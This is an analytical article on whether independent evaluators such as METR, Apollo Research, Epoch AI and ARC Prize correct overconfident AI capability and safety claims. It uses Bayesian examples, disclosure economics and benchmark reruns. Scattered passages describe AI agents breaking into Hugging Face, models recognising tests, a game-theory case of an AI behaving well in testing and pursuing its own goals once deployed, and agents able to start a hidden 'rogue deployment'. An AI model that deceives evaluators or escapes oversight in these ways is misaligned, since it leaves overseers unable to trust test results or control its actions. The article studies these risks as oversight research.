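# Do independent evaluators reduce overconfidence in AI capability and safety claims?

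## What do outside evaluators do, and what would count as reducing overconfidence?

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test AI models, or check a company's claims about its models, without being part of that company. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. These developers also test their own models and know them better than outsiders can. But they have a commercial interest in the results because they sell the models, and they produce most of the public evidence about them.

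The practice is only a few years old. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published model evaluations since March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4 and Claude. The British government began building a testing team that November. Interest rose sharply in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies.

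### Claims, and ways of being too sure of them

A capability claim is a statement of what a model can or cannot do, for example that it reaches a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) or that it cannot yet automate research. A safety claim is a statement that the risk from a model, with its safeguards in place, is below some level. Anthropic made both kinds of claim in an August 2026 risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose). It made a capability claim when it described how far its models were speeding up its own research, and a safety claim when it judged that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15th was low.

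In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also said that the public report "understates" the speed-up. So a developer can be right about the risk and still be too sure of how little its models do. Often the two claims depend on each other more than they did here. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the harm. If an outside evaluator finds that it can, the developer has to rely on its safeguards or on evidence that the model would not try.

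Overconfidence means being more certain than the evidence supports. In everyday talk about AI, the word suggests hype, and sometimes that is accurate, as when a developer publishes a benchmark score that overstates how well the model performs elsewhere. OpenAI has pointed out that the "harness", the set-up through which a model uses tools and keeps track of a long task, can change key aspects of performance.

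A developer can also underestimate a dangerous ability. A test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and computing power that the testers gave it. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations, and argues that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified. Developers can make the same mistake about safeguards, by underestimating what attackers can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists this as a common flaw in safety reasoning, since a simple technique might get past the defence.

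Evaluators reduce overconfidence both when they correct an inflated score and when they find a missed ability or a flaw in a safeguard. The first kind of correction makes a model look weaker and the second makes it look more dangerous, so they push public opinion in opposite directions.

The ideal is calibration, a match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a developer attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about ninety should be true. Nobody can check safety claims about frontier models this way, because there are too few of them, the disasters in question are rare or have never happened, and developers usually state their confidence in words rather than numbers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, a claim that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk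 Report* (2025) examines. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos Preview, likely had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, notes that the company was only "moderately confident" in this claim. These hedges are honest, but it is hard to think of an event that would show that "moderately confident" was the wrong level of confidence.

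Outside evaluators can check whether a developer's evidence justifies its certainty. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use. The survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions meant that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This finding does not show that the conclusion was false.

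### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification.

METR concentrates on autonomy, or how much a model can do without human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Apollo Research looks for scheming, its term for models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. In July 2026, it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety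 agreement with four firms*. SecureBio covers biology.

Epoch AI and ARC Prize mostly check capability claims, and they can do much of this without inside access to a company. Epoch AI is a research institute that runs many developers' models through the same benchmarks and publishes the scores side by side. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that creates its own series of puzzles, called ARC-AGI, and verifies models' scores on them.

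The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the mission of the UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, so its first audience is the state. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names both among the company's outside partners. Government teams have an advantage where the relevant knowledge is classified, as it is for much of weapons science.

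Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are of the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no pay for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from developers and has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What they actually do

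An outside evaluator's simplest job is to rerun a benchmark, giving the model the same problems to see whether the developer's score comes out again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that a faithful rerun may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and that outsiders often struggle to get these. Reruns can expose errors in the original code, biases in the scoring, and results that change substantially with small changes in wording. Some disagreement remains even when everyone does the work properly, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

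In model testing, evaluators use their own tasks and methods. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Teams working on biology and hacking could test the model with and without its safety measures, and several groups could read its chain of thought, the text a model generates before its answer. This text can show signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Apollo Research (2026) lists four recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose reasoning during evaluations included speculation that they were being tested. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness, which would make a test that finds no problems harder to interpret as models improve.

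In a document review, the evaluator reads the developer's argument and evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the argument, without running new tests. This suits experiments that few outsiders could repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to find out whether a malicious user could turn it into a dangerous tool for biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big developers can manage training at that scale, and OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method over several weeks. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation, and a reader cannot catch faults that emerge only in testing.

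A high-access assessment draws on a developer's internal data, unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one that covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR carried out another assessment, at Anthropic alone, over about eleven weeks from August to October 2026.

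Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a sustained period. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for a six-person team to spend four months at OpenAI. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) regard the access at OpenAI as much narrower than the company had promised.

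One argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that they could test models earlier. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't determine whether the argument about timing is sound.

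The Frontier Model Forum identifies three purposes for outside assessment. Confirmation means examining how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow, for example by rerunning benchmarks or reviewing documents. Robustness means testing a safety claim with a different method from the developer's, such as when Apollo uses its own scenarios or hired attackers try to break a safeguard. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A high-access assessment can serve all three purposes at once.

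The Forum's members are the firms under assessment, and it holds that outside checks complement internal ones and do not replace them. Its scheme also leaves out general performance tests, which excludes much of what Epoch AI and ARC Prize do. Still, the division is useful for thinking about overconfidence. A reviewer who confirms the developer's work stays within the developer's framing of the problem and may inherit its blind spots, which a tester with a different method is more likely to find. Supplementation, by the Forum's account, is less about evaluating claims. It may well improve a claim before publication, in which case there is no public error to correct.

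Confirmation and robustness both need a claim definite enough to check. The design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) depends on such claims because evaluators set out to verify or falsify what the developer says about safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that what companies now say about losing control of AI is too general and imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own view. If she is right, an evaluator will often be unable to show that a developer was overconfident, because the developer never made an exact claim, though the evidence could still change what readers believe.

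### From a finding to a better claim

An evaluator reduces overconfidence only if it learns something true and reports it, the developer or a government believes the report, and a claim or decision changes as a result.

The process can fail at the start if elicitation is weak or the model recognises the test. Reporting can also succeed for one audience and fail for another. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on its eleven-week assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had a contractual right to redact confidential information before publication, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could read all of METR's reasoning, but other readers have to take more of it on trust.

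Belief is harder to observe. In a post that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If he already held those views, METR corrected only his company's public account, not his beliefs. Agreement may also not affect what a company does. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

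The gpt-oss review comes close to showing, on a small scale, the whole chain from outside criticism to a revised claim. The assessors found gaps in the method and told OpenAI, which changed its final training process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and although it describes a better experiment, OpenAI does not say that its verdict on the model changed.

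All four links have to hold, so the chain is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each link held four times in five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about two times in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Nobody has measured the real figures, and most of the available evidence bears on only one or two links. A published rerun of a benchmark can show that the evaluator learned something and reported it, but not whether the developer withdrew its own number. When a developer delays a release, the decision is public, but it is usually unclear whether an outsider influenced it.

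## How can an outside check correct a confident claim, and how can it make matters worse?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much an outside test should change a reader's mind. The change depends on how likely the reader thought the danger was before the test (the prior), how often the test raises an alarm when the danger is present, and how often it raises one when the danger is absent.

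### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous ability. An outside evaluator's test detects the ability 60% of the time when a model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a model lacks it. For an imaginary batch of 20,000 models, the results come out like this:

| Test result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Total | Share with the ability |
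|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 600 | 950 | 1,550 | 38.7% |
| Clean | 400 | 18,050 | 18,450 | 2.2% |
| All models | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 5.0% |

A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 2.2%, and an alarm raises it to about 39%. The calculation is quicker using the odds of danger, which start at 1 to 19. An alarm is 12 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (0.60 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 12. A clean result multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40 / 0.95).

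Even after an alarm, the model is more likely harmless than not, and the rarer the danger, the more likely it is to be harmless. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a medical example in which a test errs once in 10,000 cases and about ten people in a million have the disease. In a million people, the test finds those ten and also flags about a hundred healthy people, so a positive result means only a 9% chance of disease. An evaluator who announces a rare danger based on one alarm can therefore be overconfident too.

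One alarm may also fail to settle an argument when the two sides start from different priors. A developer who starts at 0.1% instead of 5% can accept the evaluator's alarm, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still put the probability of danger at only about 1.2%. The test can't resolve their disagreement about the prior.

Suppose the evaluator wants to stay on good terms with developers and turns half of its alarms into clean reports. That moves 775 models into the clean group, 300 of them dangerous. The clean group now has 700 dangerous models out of 19,225, about 3.6%. A reader who doesn't know this and still takes a clean report to mean a 2.2% chance of danger has become overconfident because of the evaluator. If the reader had ignored the report and stayed at 5%, the estimate would have been slightly closer to the truth and erred on the side of caution.

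An honest evaluator can do more damage than this through weak elicitation. If the test detects the ability only 20% of the time, rather than the advertised 60%, a clean result supports about a 4.2% chance that the model has the ability. A reader who believes the advertised rate will again put the chance at 2.2%.

### How much a clean result can show

In the example, each model either passes or fails a single test. In practice, a test may consist of hundreds of prompts, and the harm in question may appear in very few of the answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and a safer one does so once in 2,000. If 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, produce no harmful answers, the odds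 that the tested model is the worse one fall only to 0.77 times what they were. A reader who had put the chance of that at 5% should lower it to about 3.9%. The worse model would pass this test 59% of the time.

The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the harm gets rarer. To cut the odds tenfold, an evaluator needs 458 clean prompts if the worse model's rate is one in 100, and about 46,000 if it is one in 10,000. Kaur assumes these rates and does not measure them. The calculation also treats the prompts as roughly independent, but many benchmarks contain families of near-paraphrases, so the number actually needed is higher. Ordinary benchmarks are still useful for common harms, since a clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence when the rate is one in 100.

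Better testing helps more than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, while the fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the attackers would also succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that single failure, because the outcome depends so little on whether the model is safe. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred greatly overstates the evidence.

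A reader can only do this arithmetic if the evaluator knows its detection rate. Evaluators can measure that rate with a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the 60% in the example is really 20%. Even a good result on the control may overstate the detection rate for the target model, which may recognise that it is being tested when the control did not.

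### Errors that the evaluator and the developer share

An evaluator is usually called independent if it has no financial ties to the developer. Such ties can affect whether it reports what it finds, but what it finds depends on a different kind of independence, whether its errors differ from the developer's.

Suppose the developer has run the test in the table and got a clean result, so the chance of danger is 2.2%. An outside evaluator then runs a second test with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 60% of the dangerous models the developer missed, and a second clean result lowers the chance to about 0.9%. If it has exactly the same blind spots, it misses the same 400 models, so the second clean result was certain in advance and the chance stays at 2.2%. In that case, a reader who treats the two tests as separate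 evidence believes the chance is 0.9% and underestimates it by a factor of more than two.

Most real cases probably fall in between. If a fifth of the dangerous models can't be detected by either test and the tests' errors are otherwise unrelated, a model that passes both has about a 1.4% chance of being dangerous.

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer but uses the developer's prompts, tools and scoring rules may add very little evidence when the developer's own tests found no problems. It can still reveal whether the developer misreported the result, which is useful if readers doubted the developer's honesty. A paid contractor with a new method may find more, but readers then have to consider whether it would publish unfavorable results.

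Some blind spots come from the model being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have goals its developers did not intend. If the evaluator decides against deployment, both get nothing. If the AI is deployed, it gains by taking the action it prefers, and the evaluator gains or loses depending on that action. An AI that can tell a test from real use does best by behaving well in the test and taking its preferred action once deployed. If it can't tell them apart, it has to behave the same way in both, and a good test will show any bad behaviour. An AI that recognises both the developer's test and the outside evaluator's will therefore pass both.

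When developers and evaluators both use AI models to grade answers or read transcripts, those models may introduce the same mistakes into both sets of results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate models or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If that trend continues, evaluators who use more capable graders will provide a less independent check.

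A panel of graders solves only part of this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging removes the errors that differ between graders but not the ones they share, and warns that choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent failures. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, ten graders whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 still have 55% of the error variance of one grader, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 50%.

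An evaluator may also lack the evidence that would reveal the fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that AI judges miss defects when the evidence lies in surrounding context they cannot see. When another system automatically acted on the judges' reports, it also introduced new defects, and the result could be worse than with no intervention. Because the study tested AI judges, the size of the effect may not carry over to organisations like METR or Apollo Research. But a developer that changes a sound safeguard in response to a false alarm would be making the same mistake.

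### When only welcome reports appear

In the example, the evaluator relabelled its alarms. A developer can get a similar result without making false statements by publishing only the clean reports. Economists were studying this problem long before AI evaluators existed, mostly in cases where sellers know more about a product than their customers do.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the exact number.

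Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. By disclosing everything, the salesman can always have the product judged at the quality those facts support, so he never accepts a lower judgement. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they never underrate a product, they can't overrate one either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing facts. In this model, buyers always treat silence as bad news, and the salesman discloses everything even if no law requires it.

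According to Milgrom, this depends on buyers being able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know", that is, to detect when something is missing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports that in models in this field, full disclosure commonly breaks down when the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no evidence. A developer that publishes no outside test may have a bad result, or may never have commissioned a test.

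In the worked example, suppose that developers publish every clean result and stay silent about alarms. If readers know that every model was tested, silence means an alarm, and they should put the chance of danger at 39%. If only nine in ten models were tested, chosen without regard to risk, the estimate after silence falls to 19%, and if only half were, it falls to 7.4%. A public notice that a test has begun, issued before anyone knows the result, would therefore make later silence much more informative, even if it gave no details.

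Disclosure costs can be another honest reason for a developer to stay silent. A report on biological weapons might help someone make one, and a report on training methods might help a competitor. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it is larger than the benefit of disclosing. A little legal and editorial work would not explain why a developer kept a very favourable report to itself. The same reasoning applies to passages that a developer redacts from a published report, as long as readers can see that something is missing and roughly what it was about.

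Selection can also weaken the reports that do appear. In a second version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer commissions two tests with unrelated errors and publishes one clean result if it gets one. That result supports a figure of 3.3%, not 2.2%. With five tests, it supports 4.6%, which is hardly better than no test. Every word of the published report may be accurate, but it omits the number of tests.

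All this assumes the audience is suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in a laboratory game where a sender held information and could reveal it to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. Readers of safety claims about frontier models hardly ever get such feedback, so it would be rash to rely on their suspicion to force disclosure.

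### Scoring claims against what happens

Weather forecasters do get regular feedback, and they have long had a way to grade their forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale for judging forecasts. The Brier score, in its common form, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

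Suppose four models are released and one later proves to have a dangerous ability. The developer gave each model a 5% chance of having it, so its score is (3 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 4 = 0.2275, where a lower score is better. Someone who gave each model a 25% chance scores 0.1875. That person is perfectly calibrated on these four models despite having no idea which one was dangerous. An evaluator who gave 60% to the dangerous model and 10% to each of the others scores 0.0475. The score therefore improves with both calibration and the ability to tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

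This calculation is rarely possible for safety claims, for the same reasons that their calibration is hard to check. A phrase such as "very low" can't go into the formula, because it might mean 3% to one developer and 0.01% to another. Grossman saw the same problem in a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no third party can verify because nobody has defined "best".

Even exact probabilities are hard to check when the outcome is rare. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 for each release and another puts it at one in 1,000. If a release goes well, both get nearly perfect Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.000001, where 0 is perfect. It would take about 255 releases without a catastrophe to shift the odds between the two views tenfold, and the models and safeguards would have changed many times by then. A developer may also act on a warning and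 prevent the harm, and then nobody learns whether the original claim was wrong.

It would be more practical to score smaller claims that bear on the large one. Before outside attackers start work, a developer could state the probability that they will break a given safeguard within forty hours. The result would be known within weeks, and a few dozen such forecasts would begin to show whether the developer tends to be too sure of its defences. Developers could also replace "we observed no harmful outputs" with the highest rate of harmful outputs that is consistent with the test. Kaur calculates that no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. Poor scores on these smaller claims would be a reason to distrust a developer's larger ones, though good scores would not prove that it is right about catastrophe.

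### What the developer would have said alone

Even with a score for every claim, it would be hard to know whether the evaluators had made a difference, because developers mostly choose who evaluates them, when, and on what. A cautious developer may invite more outsiders and also make more modest claims, so its record would look better than a rival's even if the evaluators contributed nothing. Conversely, if developers ask for help with the models that worry them most, the reviewed models will have more errors and incidents, and review will look useless or harmful even though it may have prevented worse ones.

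To measure an evaluator's effect, we would have to compare a developer's claim with the one it would have made about the same model without an evaluator, but nobody sees that second claim. Published corrections are only part of the effect. Developers may write more carefully because they expect a review, or fix an error in a draft that no outsider reads. They might also do less of their own testing because someone else is going to check.

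One remedy is for the developer to submit a sealed first draft of its claim, with a probability attached, before the evaluator begins. A third party would later compare the draft with the final version and with any evidence that had since emerged. This would show how far the claim moved during the review and whether it moved towards the truth. It would not measure the effect of expecting a review, because the developer would write the draft knowing that one was coming.

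Random assignment can measure both the effect of an outside review and the effect of expecting one. After a developer has written all the claims in a risk report, a lottery could choose which of them go to outside reviewers. Judges who don't know which claims were chosen would then grade the final versions against later evidence. To measure the effect of expecting a review, the organisers would hold another lottery before the drafting and tell the developer which topics are certain to be reviewed. A lottery could also assign evaluators to developers, much as researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did with the auditors of industrial plants. That would show whether evaluators report fewer problems when the developer chooses them.

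The difficulty is getting enough claims. If 30% of unreviewed claims were overconfident and review cut that to 15%, a study would need about 120 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten claims per report, that means 24 reports, so several developers would have to take part, probably for years. Randomly choosing which claims to review within each report keeps the number down. Claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together, but when each report supplies claims to both groups, the effect of an unusually careful or careless report largely cancels out. Randomizing whole reports instead would nearly double the requirement, to about 456 claims or 46 reports, even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same report. This estimate uses the usual correction for clustering, which Kaur applies to prompts.

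Governments could get evidence sooner by phasing in a rule. If a law required outside review for some developers a year before others, researchers could compare how the two groups' claims changed over that year. They would have to assume that both groups' claims would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is a strong assumption when there are so few companies and each changes so fast.

The cheapest study design would be to plant errors. An organiser could give evaluators a model with a hidden ability, or a risk report with a known flaw, and count how many of them find it. This would measure how well evaluators detect problems, with very little doubt about cause, but it would not show whether developers become less confident when told of flaws in their own work.

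## Do developers' capability claims hold up when outsiders check them?

Epoch AI found very little inflation in developers' benchmark scores. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the model's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the score from its own runs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap | Standard error |
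|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

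None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

It used a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error, a measure of how much a score could vary by chance. For GPT-5, the gap is 1.2 points and the standard error is 2.2, so z is about 0.55. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a z of about 1.96 in either direction. Every model in the table has a z between -1 and 1.

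This test can rule out large inflation in published scores, but not small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score has to be about 4 to 6 points too high before the test flags it. If a developer added 3 points to a score with a standard error of 2.6, the test would detect it only about one time in five.

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores are about 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. This is compatible with no inflation or with inflation of two or three points.

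Comparing the developers' and Epoch AI's results question by question could detect smaller gaps between their scores. Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as they would be if the 198 questions were a random sample from a larger pool. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that uncertainty should cancel out in a direct comparison. Developers would have to release their models' individual answers to make this possible.

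Even a perfect rerun would miss some problems. A model that saw the questions during training will score too high in both runs. Epoch AI also checked only one benchmark and one model per developer, so a developer could have inflated its other scores, or published only the benchmarks on which its model did well, without affecting the table. Epoch AI did consider whether developers had inflated GPQA scores by asking each question many times and counting only the most common answer, and found no evidence of it.

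### One model, two scores

GPQA Diamond consists of separate questions, so a model doesn't need to remember anything from one to the next. On longer tasks, memory matters a great deal, and it depends partly on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the choice of harness changed its score on these games by 37 points.

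ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense its history before it gets too long.

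These two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the lowest setting, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The setting therefore made little difference once Astra could keep its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks before the release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argues that the harness made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look much weaker than it was. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both features, Sol's score on the public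 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

Here the developer, OpenAI, accused the evaluator, ARC Prize, of weak elicitation. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible and Astra's results support it. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now plans to report and label both scores.

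Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but a widely shared comparison used one of them misleadingly. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, a huge improvement but well short of the nearly thirteenfold gain that the mixed comparison suggests.

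At the launch, OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that its score left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called the model a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize agrees that the progress is real but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

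A dispute over an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had similar causes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less computing power. So the 25% score was probably real, but it was a poor guide to how the released model would perform. Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems.

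### Publishing the best of many attempts

An outside evaluator can measure every score correctly and still publish an inflated one if developers may choose which scores to keep. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

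*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena's organisers let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. It found no private tests by academic labs, and the researchers suspect that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

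The team submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the 17-point difference was noise, and it fell within each score's margin of error of about 20 points. A developer could still have kept the higher score and withdrawn the lower one. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with the same margin of error (treated as a 95% interval), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

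The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. A developer who tests several versions and releases the best one has made a better product and deserves part of the higher score. However, the organisers did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

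Private tests also give a developer more of the prompts that Arena users write, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited, so a developer could raise its leaderboard rank this way without making its model much better in general.

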